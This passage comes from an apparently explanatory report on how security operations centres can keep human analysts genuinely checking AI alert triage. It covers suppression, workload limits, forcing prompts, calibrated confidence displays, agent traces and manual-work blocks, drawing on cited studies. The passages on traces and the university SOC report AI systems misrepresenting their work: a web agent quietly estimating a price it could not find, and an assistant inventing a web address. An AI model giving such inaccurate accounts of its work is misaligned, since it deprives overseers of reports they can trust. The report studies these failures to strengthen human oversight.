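Ndichu and colleagues point out that most ranking studies measure how accurately a system classifies alerts, but not how many attacks it ranks high enough for analysts to examine. They recommend setting the cut-off at the number of alerts that analysts can handle in a day and comparing the results with a ranking by severity alone. The example SOC would count how many of the day's 10 attacks are among the first 240 alerts. People also need to examine a random sample from below the cut-off, because otherwise the SOC will confirm attacks mainly among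 the alerts it already ranks highly.

### Suppression with an expiry date

Suppression hides alerts under specific conditions and leaves the rule active otherwise. Suppose the customer that normally uses a rival product tries out AnyDesk on three laptops for two weeks. The SOC could suppress only the alerts for connections from the help desk to those laptops until the trial ends.

Without an expiry date, the suppression might stay in place for years. An intruder who took over a help desk computer could then use AnyDesk on those laptops without raising an alert. When a suppression expires, somebody has to decide whether the reason for it still holds, unless the SOC renews suppressions automatically. The SOC should still record the suppressed alerts and have people examine a sample. It can also count suppressions with no named owner and those renewed several times.

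Machine-learning filters can suppress alerts on a much larger scale. Ndichu and colleagues report a test on one company's logs in which a filter cut false positives by 53%, but the researchers did not test how it performed over a longer period. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) repeats the criticism that such filters are "end of pipe" solutions, which deal with bad alerts after badly written rules have produced them.

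According to Ndichu and colleagues, filters in working SOCs typically have to keep the share of real threats they suppress below 2%. At 10 attacks a day, suppressing 2% would mean losing one attack every five days. Filters can also become less accurate as attacks and normal behaviour change, so a SOC should test them on alerts newer than those they learned from. Mixing old and new alerts in training and testing makes the results look too good.

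### A limit per analyst-hour

Factories and power plants have long had limits on alarms. EEMUA 191, a British industry guide, and ISA-18.2, an American standard, both list about one alarm per operator every 10 minutes as acceptable in normal operation. ISA-18.2 sets the manageable maximum at about two every 10 minutes, and more than 10 in 10 minutes counts as a flood.

Alarm rates for plants don't transfer well to security alerts, even though one every 10 minutes matches the example SOC's rate of six examinations an hour. A plant alarm is supposed to mean that the operator must act, and the operator usually knows how, whereas most security alerts start an investigation that ends in no action. In Kohgadai's survey, a thorough investigation took a median of about 45 minutes. At that pace, the example SOC could investigate only 53 alerts in its 40 hours a day, about half of those the AI flags.

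A SOC should therefore set its limit from the time its own analysts need, and leave some slack. Let t be the average time per examination and u the share of the analyst's time that urgent alerts take up. If alerts arrive at random and examination times vary widely, the average wait before a single analyst starts on an alert is

t × u / (1 − u)

If each examination takes 10 minutes, the wait is 40 minutes when urgent alerts fill 80% of analysts' time and more than three hours when they fill 95%. In the example, flagged alerts take up about 42% of the analysts' time, so the wait would be around seven minutes. Analysts can spend the rest of their time on cleared alerts, provided they set those aside when a flagged alert arrives.

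Analysts may stay within a limit by closing alerts after a glance, and attackers can take advantage of a team that is this hurried. Ndichu and colleagues define the uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, so an alert that someone closed without reading still counts as decided. The SOC should therefore also track how long analysts spend on each alert and how long alerts wait. The most common SOC metric in Crowley's survey, reported by 70% of respondents, was the number of incidents handled. It shows how busy a team is, but not whether its analysts hurried or what they left undone.

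When alerts exceed the limit, the manager has to choose which types analysts won't examine. The SOC should record those alerts as unexamined rather than harmless, so that an AI trained on past decisions doesn't learn to close similar alerts.

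## Presenting the AI's findings so that analysts check them

Suppose the AI clears the AnyDesk alert at the customer that uses a rival product, and an analyst opens it for review. A green banner at the top of the screen reads "Harmless, 96% confidence". Below it is a two-sentence explanation that the help desk was connected to the laptop. The analyst can open the logs or close the alert with one click.

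In this case the AI is wrong. The help desk's session ended at 14:20, and the AnyDesk connection began at 14:32 from an address outside the company. An analyst who compared the two records would notice the gap within seconds, but nothing on this screen prompts anyone to do that. There are several ways to improve the screen, and some take much more of the analysts' 40 hours a day than others.

### Deciding before the verdict appears

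Analysts who see that the AI has called something harmless can finish the job by agreeing. If they have to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, they need some basis for it, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again. Designers call features that interrupt quick agreement "cognitive forcing functions".

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs that made people ask for the AI's advice, wait for it, or make their own decision before seeing it. These designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did, but people tended to dislike the ones that worked best.

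Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people predicted violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations, and they did worst with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a ten-second pause after the AI's recommendation, imposed only on people whose trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10. The pause improved both their reliance on the AI and their accuracy. Pausing for ten seconds on each of the example SOC's 240 examinations would take 40 minutes a day, and analysts might not use that time to check the AI's findings.

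Asking analysts a specific question may work better than making them pause. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some people had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some had to do both. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental load, and asking both questions brought no further benefit. People rated the "what if" question as more helpful, so analysts' opinions of a prompt are a poor guide to whether it works. In the AnyDesk case, the assumption to question is that the help desk made the connection.

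None of these experiments used security analysts. The closest is *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025), in which 13 people without SOC experience classified network intrusions. The assistant selected evidence and showed how it counted for and against each type of attack, but did not recommend an answer. Accuracy rose by 21% and the time per alert fell by 24%. The assistant's choice of evidence could explain the whole improvement, so the experiment only weakly supports withholding a verdict. Singh and colleagues also warn that delaying advice can lead experienced people to ignore it when it is right.

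Analysts who decide before seeing the AI's verdict have to examine the alert in full, which takes about 10 minutes in the example SOC, while reading a verdict takes perhaps two. Deciding first makes most sense where analysts already examine alerts independently, as in reviews of cleared alerts. For other alerts, the screen can show the evidence above the verdict. This adds almost no work, but an analyst in a hurry can scroll past the evidence.

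### Confidence figures

A confidence figure should help analysts decide where to spend their time. The AI's raw score may not do this, because alerts it scores at 96% may turn out to be harmless more or less often than that. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* proposes calibrating the scores, which means adjusting them to match how often the AI has been right, and then comparing them with a threshold based on the cost of mistakes. An analyst should escalate when the chance of an attack is at least

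cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, analysts should escalate any alert with more than about a 1% chance of being an attack. When a calibrated AI rates an alert "96% harmless", the chance of an attack is 4%, so the analyst should escalate it even though the figure looks reassuring. A screen that shows "4% chance of attack, escalate above 1%" gives the same probability and makes it clear that the alert should be escalated.

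The proposal has been tested only in a simulation, in which misaligned confidence displays greatly increased the number of missed attacks. But the simulation assumed that analysts who saw raw scores would escalate only when the score was above 70%, and much of the result follows from that assumption.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested four displays on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each display.

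| Display | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18 seconds | 38 |
| Short written explanation | 71% | 17 seconds | 42 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21 seconds | 58 |
| Confidence, with an explanation on request | 82% | 19 seconds | 50 |

The confidence-only display did worst, and 42% of participants said they glanced at it but rarely inspected the details. The differences in time are too small to matter. However, Rajhans doesn't separate the alerts on which the AI was right from those on which it was wrong. A display could score well because people followed good advice, even if it did nothing to help them catch errors. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, and describes the recommendations as preliminary.

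### Written explanations and records of the AI's steps

An explanation gives reasons that the analyst can check, but whether anyone checks them depends on the effort involved. In five experiments with 731 people, described in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. An analyst can check a sentence such as "The help desk was connected" faster if it links to the session record than if they have to find the record themselves.

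Fluent text can also hide mistakes. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) had 18 security analysts at Google compare human and AI summaries of 50 real incidents. The analysts preferred the original human summary in 61% of 211 comparisons and the AI's in 39%. They said the AI had left out important details in 35% of comparisons and got facts wrong in 42%. One AI summary implied that malware had been blocked before it could run, when its first stage had already run. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, dates from 2024, and current models probably make fewer such errors.

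Analysts took an average of 250 seconds to edit the AI's draft and 310 to write a summary from scratch, a difference that could be due to chance. Two other analysts compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries, and preferred the edited drafts 77% of the time and the originals 11%. But analysts wrote the originals during ordinary work and edited the AI's drafts for a study, so some of the improvement may come from extra care. The reviewers' preferences also don't measure how many of the AI's errors the editors left in.

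An AI agent can show its steps as well as its conclusion, in a record called a trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the traces of an agent that browsed the web to answer questions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people used the agent's existing display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. After six failed attempts to find the youth price, the agent estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the correct answer.

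The second study compared three shorter displays. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written account linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages that mistake, because a sensible plan can contain a badly executed step.

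In the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace and compared this new display with the existing one. People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one, which is not a meaningful gain. They took 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one, but with so few people this difference could be due to chance. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, up from 3.6 with the old one.

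The green check marks beside completed requirements may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers placed them by hand but relied on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete still got a check mark. An AI triage agent that ticks "help desk session confirmed" could mislead an analyst in the same way.

Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for but not found. This is especially important in triage, because Tsegai and colleagues found that missed attacks were strongly associated with incomplete searches. An alert screen should therefore list the searches that returned nothing and the relevant sources the AI never opened.

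### Raw evidence in a university SOC

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) observed analysts as they began to use an AI assistant on real alerts. Over 14 months of fieldwork, two doctoral researchers worked as tier 1 analysts in the SOC of a large university and built the assistant around the job they had learned. With read-only access to the SOC's systems, it searched for evidence, reached a verdict and drafted the report that closes a ticket, the SOC's record of an alert.

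In the last four months, other analysts could choose to use the assistant. Six did, on 108 tickets, and three of them handled 100 of those. The researchers measured how much of each draft's wording survived in the report that the analyst filed. Even a report written from scratch scores about 50%, because it mentions the same machines and addresses. Analysts mostly kept a draft nearly whole or discarded it. At least 95% of the wording survived in 59 tickets, less than 75% survived in 28, and the other 21 fell in between. Analysts sent the assistant a follow-up message on only 17 tickets.

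At first, the assistant reported its search results as text, and analysts were reluctant to rely on it. One insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each page it consulted. The language model could produce only text, so analysts knew it had not invented the images. Analysts put only three tickets through the assistant in the four weeks before this change, and 105 afterwards. Its share of the SOC's tickets rose from 1.4% in those first weeks to 48% in the last four.

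The screenshots probably helped, but three tickets are too few to compare how analysts treated the drafts before and after. The researchers also later revised the assistant's instructions, and analysts had time to get used to the assistant. And a screenshot proves only that a search took place. In the AnyDesk case, a genuine screenshot of the help desk's session would still support the wrong verdict unless the connection record were next to it.

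Analysts were more willing to keep the assistant's evidence than its verdict. They used at least some of the draft's text in 91% of tickets but agreed with its verdict in 67%. In 34 tickets they removed the assistant's recommended action, and they never added or escalated one. They often had good reasons to disagree. The assistant called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of these as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from one rule about a tunnelling service. The analysts knew that students at the university commonly run this service on their own devices, but the assistant did not have this information.

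The published counts also imply that analysts agreed with all 38 of the assistant's "benign" verdicts. Of the 36 verdicts they changed, they made 34 less serious and two more serious. If the assistant was right about all 38 benign alerts, analysts who checked thoroughly and analysts who copied the verdict would have filed the same reports. The record would also look the same if the assistant had missed an attack and the analyst had agreed. Nobody re-examined the tickets independently, so the study can't show whether analysts agreed because the assistant was right or because they deferred to it.

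Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts were not independent judges of accuracy, but take the errors the analysts caught as a sign of vigilance. One analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from, and it turned out the assistant had invented it. The analyst was right to ask, but we can't tell from the errors analysts caught how many they missed.

The results may not apply to a typical tier 1 team either. Managers gave access only to experienced analysts who had worked there for at least six months. Those analysts chose whether to use the assistant and on which tickets. The assistant ran small models, mostly GLM-4.7-Flash, on the SOC's own hardware, and analysts may treat a stronger model differently.

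Analysts could also write their own instructions for the assistant. They kept a median of 98% of its wording when it followed their instructions, compared with 70% under the original ones. Their instructions may have produced better drafts, or people may be quicker to accept a report written in their own style.

The time savings are uncertain too. The three main users took a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes to close a ticket. Before the trial, the first had estimated about 15 minutes for a usual ticket by hand, the second 10 to 20, and the third 8 for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. Banstola and colleagues report a saving of 30–50%, but this figure relies on the analysts' own estimates.

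Analysts deleted the assistant's statements of uncertainty from 26 reports. Anyone who later read one of those tickets would not learn that the AI had been unsure. A SOC should keep the original draft with the report.

### A required checklist

A checklist works on a different weakness, which is that analysts settle on an answer after looking at one piece of evidence. In the experiment by Kersten and colleagues, five junior analysts followed a procedure with one stage for each of the four kinds of evidence, while five others worked in their usual way. None of them had an AI verdict. Accuracy was 92% with the procedure and 82% without it. The result that accurate assessments were 2.5 times as likely refers to odds:

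(92 / 8) / (82 / 18) ≈ 2.5

The improvement came entirely from recognising more real attacks. Analysts with the procedure recognised 39 of 44 (89%), and the others recognised 29 of 44 (66%). Each group wrongly escalated 3 of the 56 harmless alerts that a senior analyst had labelled. Sensitivity (d′) therefore rose from about 2.0 to 2.8, so the analysts had not simply become more willing to escalate. The group with the procedure escalated more of the unlabelled alerts, 25 compared with 15, but even if all of those were false alarms, d′ would still have risen to about 2.6.

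The analysts' notes suggest how the procedure helped. One analyst working without it dismissed an alert about contact with an attacker's server because the connection had contained only 10 packets of data, "below 50", but that cut-off was meant for password guessing. Another alert was of a type that the SOC's analysts considered almost always false, but analysts who followed the procedure found a second alert that pointed to the same attack and escalated both.

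However, the recruits were not randomly assigned to groups. The first five got the procedure and extra training, and the next five got neither. All the attacks involved malware, and the researchers did not measure how long the procedure took.

In a follow-up, *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) built the checklist into the SOC's SIEM. The tool has a tab for each stage and runs some of the searches automatically. Four junior analysts used it in 36 investigations, which the researchers compared with earlier investigations by five analysts who had no checklist. When the alert came from a real attack, analysts with the checklist looked at related alerts every time, compared with half the time without it. They also needed a median of 5.5 steps instead of 8.

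For harmless alerts, the median stayed at about four steps, but analysts sometimes kept looking after they had enough evidence to close a simple alert. The study didn't test accuracy, and a count of steps is only a rough measure of time. More than half of its alerts came from attacks, so it also doesn't show whether analysts would keep filling in the checklist carefully after hundreds of harmless alerts.

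A SOC could limit the extra work by listing facts that justify stopping early, such as proof that no connection was made. Without such a list, analysts may go back to rules of thumb like "below 50". The AI can gather the evidence for each item, but the analyst should fill in the answers. Otherwise the list becomes another set of AI answers that analysts can approve without checking.

### The AnyDesk alert on a better screen

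These findings suggest a different layout for the AnyDesk alert.

| Part of the screen | Poor layout | Better layout |
|---|---|---|
| Top | "Harmless, 96% confidence" | "Who connected to this laptop at 14:32?" |
| Evidence | Logs behind a link | The help desk's session record and the AnyDesk connection record, side by side, each linked to its source |
| Gaps | Not shown | "Owner of the outside address: not found. File transfers: not searched." |
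| Analyst's judgement | One click, after the verdict | "Close" or "escalate" with a one-line reason, before the verdict |
| AI's explanation | "The help desk was connected" | After the analyst's answer, with its main assumption: "The help desk made this connection" |
| Confidence | 96% | "4% chance of attack, escalate above 1%", also after the analyst's answer |

The analyst now starts with a question they can answer only by reading the two records, and sees that the help desk's session ended 12 minutes before the connection began. If they overlook this and choose "close", the AI's stated assumption gives them a second chance to notice it. Whoever investigates next can also use the list of gaps to decide where to begin.

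Suppose the checklist adds two minutes to every examination. The example SOC could then examine 200 alerts a day instead of 240, and would have to drop 40 of its 140 reviews of cleared alerts. The missed attack would be among those 40 on about one day in 72. If the checklist raised the analysts' hit rate from 66% to 89%, as in the first experiment, they would recognise about two more of the nine attacks among the flagged alerts every day. The checklist would be worthwhile even if the real gain were a tenth of that.

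Nobody has tested all of these changes together, and their benefits may not add up, since Ghosh and colleagues found that two prompts worked no better than one. A SOC should therefore start with the easiest changes, which are putting the two records side by side and listing the gaps, and then add the others one at a time.

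## Assigning routine manual work to people who supervise automation

A better screen does little for an analyst whose attention has drifted or who has forgotten how to read a connection record. Managers who worry about this often assign some manual work, which may mean any of three practices with different purposes.

| Practice | Example in a SOC | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Returning a task that the AI normally does | An analyst triages eight alerts without seeing the AI's verdicts | Attention now, knowledge of how the alerts and the AI behave, and lasting skill |
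| Adding an unrelated chore | An analyst updates the on-call list during a quiet hour | Attention now, by relieving boredom |
| Requiring a regular reading or log | An analyst writes down every hour how many alerts the AI has cleared | Knowledge of how the system is behaving |

Automating a task turns it into an extra monitoring task for the operator, as *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) explains, and people are poor at prolonged monitoring. Returning the task to the operator for a while replaces the monitoring with work that people do better.

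### Ten minutes of manual control

The main evidence comes from a flight simulator. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people steer and manage fuel by hand for three 30-minute sessions while an automated system watched the engine display. Participants also had to notice any engine malfunction that the automation missed. The groups differed in who took over the engine display for ten minutes in the middle of the second session:

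- In one group, everyone did.
- In another, only the people whose detection had fallen short of a set standard did.
- In the control groups, nobody did.

All the groups noticed few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then handled the display manually for ten minutes noticed significantly more failures afterwards than the control groups.

The percentages come from an early account of what appears to be the same experiment, published in Morrison (1993), *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a collection of conference papers. None of the 18 participants was a pilot. They detected about 35% of failures before the manual block, and the two groups that took the display back detected about 62% after it. In an earlier experiment, people detected over 75% of malfunctions when they monitored the engines manually and about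 32% when they supervised the automation. Ten minutes of manual work therefore seems to have recovered more than half of the drop in detection under automation.

Another paper in the collection reports that detection was 60% in the first ten minutes after the manual block, compared with roughly 30% in the control group, but that the difference then shrank. (The two papers give different numbers of sessions, three and four, so the follow-up lasted either 40 or 70 minutes.) A further group took over the display manually twice, half an hour apart, and maintained its improvement. Experienced pilots also improved after a manual block, from a higher starting point.

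It isn't clear why the manual work helped. People may only have needed a change, in which case an unrelated chore might have worked as well, but no group was given one. Or they may have needed to see more malfunctions. In a related experiment, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, programmed 16 malfunctions into every ten minutes, and the more reliable version of the automation left only two of them for the person to catch. At those rates, someone doing the task manually deals with as many malfunctions in ten minutes as they would in 80 minutes of supervision. If the extra malfunctions are what helped, a SOC can't get the same benefit from ordinary alerts, because so few of them are attacks.

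### Later experiments and shorter cycles

Two later experiments found no lasting gain. Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, tested 54 students, half of whom repeatedly took the monitoring task back for five minutes after about 20 minutes of automation. That half detected more malfunctions while they had manual control, but not after the automation resumed. Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013), in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, tested 60 people, comparing groups that took the task back midway with a control group that never did, and found no significant effect of taking it back.

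Mustapha Mouloua, who worked on the 1996 experiment, supervised Jones's research and co-wrote Stader's paper, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain their results. Five minutes may have been too short for Jones's participants. Stader and colleagues used two versions of the simulator, and people monitored significantly better on one than on the other, which could have hidden a modest effect. But the original groups were also small, and small experiments often overstate gains. A manager should treat the jump from 35% to 62% as the best case.

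In *Teaming with Technology*, Johnson analysed experiments from 2000 to 2025 in which people and machines traded tasks as conditions changed. On average, workload fell, and performance and safety improved moderately. These averages combine the effects of handing work to the machine and taking it back, so they are weak evidence about the effect of periods of manual work alone.

The timing of manual work also seems to matter. Twenty-four pilots flew a simulated hour that was busy at the beginning and end. Those who took back an engine display from the automation in the quiet middle noticed more of the automation's failures, and the gain lasted into the final phase. Those who had to take it back in the busy phases did no better than pilots who never did. The first group also had help with steering during the busy phases, which may explain part of the difference, but a quiet period is still the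 safer time to schedule manual work.

It is less certain how often people can switch between automatic and manual control without performing worse. Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, automated one of three flight tasks for ten minutes at a time, and their 24 participants did no worse when they returned to manual control. In preliminary results from Morrison's collection, people whose steering was automated for two minutes at a time did worse the more often it switched, though their performance dropped less when they chose when to switch.

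In *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) tested cycles of 15, 30 and 60 seconds with six pilots and concluded that very short cycles disrupt performance. But the pilots steered more accurately with 15-second cycles than with 60-second ones, which doesn't fit that conclusion well. In any case, analysts can't sensibly switch between manual and automated triage more than once per alert. Letting them choose when to start a manual block is probably more useful than finding an ideal cycle length.

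### Boredom and unrelated chores

In a boredom experiment that Mary Cummings and colleagues published in 2013, people supervised simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours and had to give input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time. The best performer mostly stayed attentive, but the second best scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for nearly a third of the session. That person kept switching attention back to the vehicles, so some distraction may be harmless if people return to the job often enough.

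*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* warns that too little work can be as disastrous as too much, because attention slips. An unrelated chore can help. In 2011, Paul Atchley and Mark Chan reported that drivers on a monotonous simulated road kept their lane better when given a word task late in the drive. But people in the 1993 complacency experiment monitored less well when they had other tasks, so a chore that competes with supervision could do more harm than the boredom it relieves.

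The example SOC has little need for chores because its analysts already have 240 examinations to do each day, which is repetitive work but keeps them busy. At a SOC with 100 alerts a day, the same AI would flag three or four, and an analyst could wait hours for the next one. A chore is reasonable there as long as the analyst drops it when the AI flags an alert, although it won't teach them anything about attacks.

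### Readings and logs

Plant managers have long made operators keep a log so that they pay attention to a steady process. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what the numbers are. An analyst who notes every hour that the AI has cleared about 120 alerts could also record the figure without noticing it.

An analyst can still use a log to learn about alerts outside the manual block. Triaging eight alerts by hand teaches the analyst very little about the day's other 2,992. Bainbridge observed that operators who control a plant by hand remember their predictions and decisions about the process rather than its raw readings. Operators need time to build up this knowledge of the process, and some came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

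A SOC could design its log to build a similar picture. The analyst would write down how many AnyDesk alerts they expect the AI to have cleared since the morning, then look up the actual number and explain any large difference. A sudden rise might come from a new customer, or from an intruder who has found something that the AI always clears. Such a log is untested, but it takes only a few minutes and is harder to fill in without thinking.

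### When supervisors do the job themselves

Some people go back to manual work without being asked. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result from workshops with 12 experienced graders. The graders had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marking of student tests, with two exercises of 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient, and some became frustrated. Others felt useless, bored or tired.

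One grader said the answers looked like an ordinary exam, which brought back old habits. Another had a better experience concentrating on students who might fail because of an AI error. When the groups designed their own screens, two left out an accept-or-reject decision for each test so that people wouldn't feel they had to judge every one.

The workshops didn't measure how many errors the graders caught, so regrading may have been more effective than it felt to them. But the graders repeated the AI's work with its marks in front of them, which saved no time and didn't give a fully independent opinion. A manual block should cover a few alerts with the AI's verdicts hidden, and analysts should know what the SOC will do with the results.

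### Whether unused skills fade

Bainbridge argued that people who only monitor a process lose the skill to run it. They have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job is hardest. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was not possible.

Research on airline pilots supports part of this argument. In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reported on 126 pilots who flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did.

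Triage is more like the thinking involved in flying than the handling of the controls. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested both in 2014, with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. This suggests that how people supervise may matter as well as how often they practise, though it doesn't show that mind-wandering caused the loss of skill.

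The most direct evidence on AI comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find polyps. In the three months before the centres introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without AI.

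A loss of skill could explain the fall, but so could other changes. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74% more than in the first, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with the AI's help, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate. If the AI was helping, the rate should have risen, so the patients or working conditions had probably changed too.

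If the doctors did lose skill, manual blocks may not be enough to preserve analysts' skill. The doctors were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, while 40 alerts a day would take only one-sixth of analysts' time in the example SOC. Practice alone may not be enough if nobody tells people what they missed.

### How junior analysts learn triage

Bainbridge also worried that later operators would never acquire the skills of the first people to supervise an automated plant, who had usually run it by hand. Classroom teaching was a poor substitute, because these skills develop through use and feedback. SOCs face the same problem if the AI takes over tier 1 triage, where most analysts learn the job. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners caught far fewer of the AI's errors than advanced programmers did, so a SOC that stops training people in triage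 may also end up with worse supervisors.

AI can give junior analysts more real attacks to learn from. Without it, each of the example SOC's five analysts would examine 48 alerts a day and come across a real attack about once every six days. With it, each examines 20 flagged alerts a day, nearly two of which are real attacks. But those alerts come with a verdict and an explanation, so a junior can get through them without learning how to reach a verdict.

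An experiment published in 2025 by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues suggests that the way people use AI while practising affects how well they later work without it. Nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised mathematics, some of them with GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

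School mathematics is very different from triage, but a SOC could follow the same approach. For the first few months, juniors could work through alerts that colleagues have already settled, so live alerts would not be delayed. Flagged and cleared alerts would be mixed together, with the verdicts hidden. If juniors get stuck, the AI could suggest which log to search next without showing its conclusion.

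### A manual block for the example SOC

No published experiment has tested blocks of manual work in a SOC. The design below combines results from flight simulators, visual search and other fields, so a SOC should treat it as a trial.

Suppose the example SOC sets aside 40 alerts a day for triage by hand. At 10 minutes each, they take 6 hours and 40 minutes in total. Each analyst triages eight, which takes 80 minutes. If the SOC drew the 40 at random from the day's 3,000 alerts, they would contain 0.13 real attacks on average. Each analyst would find one about every 38 working days, and would otherwise only practise closing harmless alerts.

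The SOC therefore needs to add past incidents or test cases to the manual block. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that several remedies for the prevalence effect had failed, but that it helped to give searchers short periods in which targets were common and every answer got feedback. The searchers then kept a suitable criterion when targets became rare and the feedback stopped. Their task was visual search rather than triage, but the result is still the best reason to expect that a manual block with added attacks would help analysts afterwards.

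The 40 alerts might come from three sources.

| Source | Alerts a day | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from all the day's alerts | 20 | Analysts see what ordinary activity looks like |
| Cleared alerts of the types where a miss would do most harm | 16 | Analysts practise the most important judgements |
| Past incidents and test cases | 4 on average | Analysts have attacks to find |

The number of added attacks should vary from day to day. If each alert has a one-in-ten chance of being an added attack, an analyst's eight daily alerts will contain none on 43% of days, so the analyst can't assume there is one left to find. When the SOC reuses a past incident as an added attack, it should remove names and dates that would identify the incident and avoid assigning it to the analyst who originally handled it.

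About 35 of the block's 40 examinations can count towards the 140 cleared alerts a day that the SOC already planned to examine with the verdicts hidden. The block therefore adds about five examinations, or 50 minutes a day for the whole team, plus the time for feedback.

The experiments give little guidance on how long the manual work should last. Ten minutes helped in one simulator experiment and five did not in another, but ten minutes is only enough time for one alert in a SOC. Two 40-minute blocks of manual work seem reasonable, one at the start of the shift and one just before the analyst reviews cleared alerts. Two blocks can't keep someone attentive for a whole shift, since the gain in the simulator began to fade within the hour. Maintaining analysts' skill and their knowledge of the AI is a stronger reason to schedule the blocks than sustaining attention.

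### Feedback and comparison with the AI

During the block, analysts gather the evidence themselves. For each alert, they record a verdict, the fact that decided it and anything they looked for but couldn't find. They see the AI's verdict and explanation only after recording all of this.

Suppose the AnyDesk alert is in the block. The analyst notices that the connection began after the help desk's session had ended, and escalates the alert. The AI's mistaken verdict then appears. The analyst has found an attack and learned that the AI may not compare times. The SOC can now recheck other alerts that the AI cleared for the same reason.

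Analysts should learn the same day whether they caught the added attacks. Live alerts are harder to mark because nobody knows the right answer yet. If the SOC marks analysts against the AI's verdicts, it will teach them to predict the AI. When an analyst and the AI disagree, a second analyst who has seen neither verdict should decide. At the phishing trial's false-alarm rate, analysts would wrongly escalate about 13 of the 36 live alerts, and re-examining those 13 would take more than two hours a day. A SOC with a rate that high will need a smaller block.

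Even a well-designed block can turn into busywork. A manager or assessor could look for these signs:

- For months, nobody has changed a detection rule, a playbook or the AI's instructions because of something an analyst found in a block.
- Analysts finish much faster than they used to and catch fewer of the added attacks.
- Their notes repeat the wording of the alert, or look the same from one alert to the next.
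- They look up the AI's verdict before recording their own.
- They can tell which alerts are test cases before they have examined the evidence.

If analysts recognise the test cases, the SOC needs ones that are harder to distinguish from real cases. If nobody uses the findings from the blocks of manual work, the SOC should start using those findings or stop holding the blocks.

### Whether manual work delays the response

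Analysts take much longer to read alerts that the AI can read in seconds, so a manual block could give an intruder more time to move through the network. To avoid this, the AI can still read every alert as soon as it arrives, including those in the block, while the analyst works on a copy. If the AI flags an alert in the block, a colleague handles it at once. This would happen to fewer than one of the 20 randomly drawn alerts a day, so little work would be duplicated.

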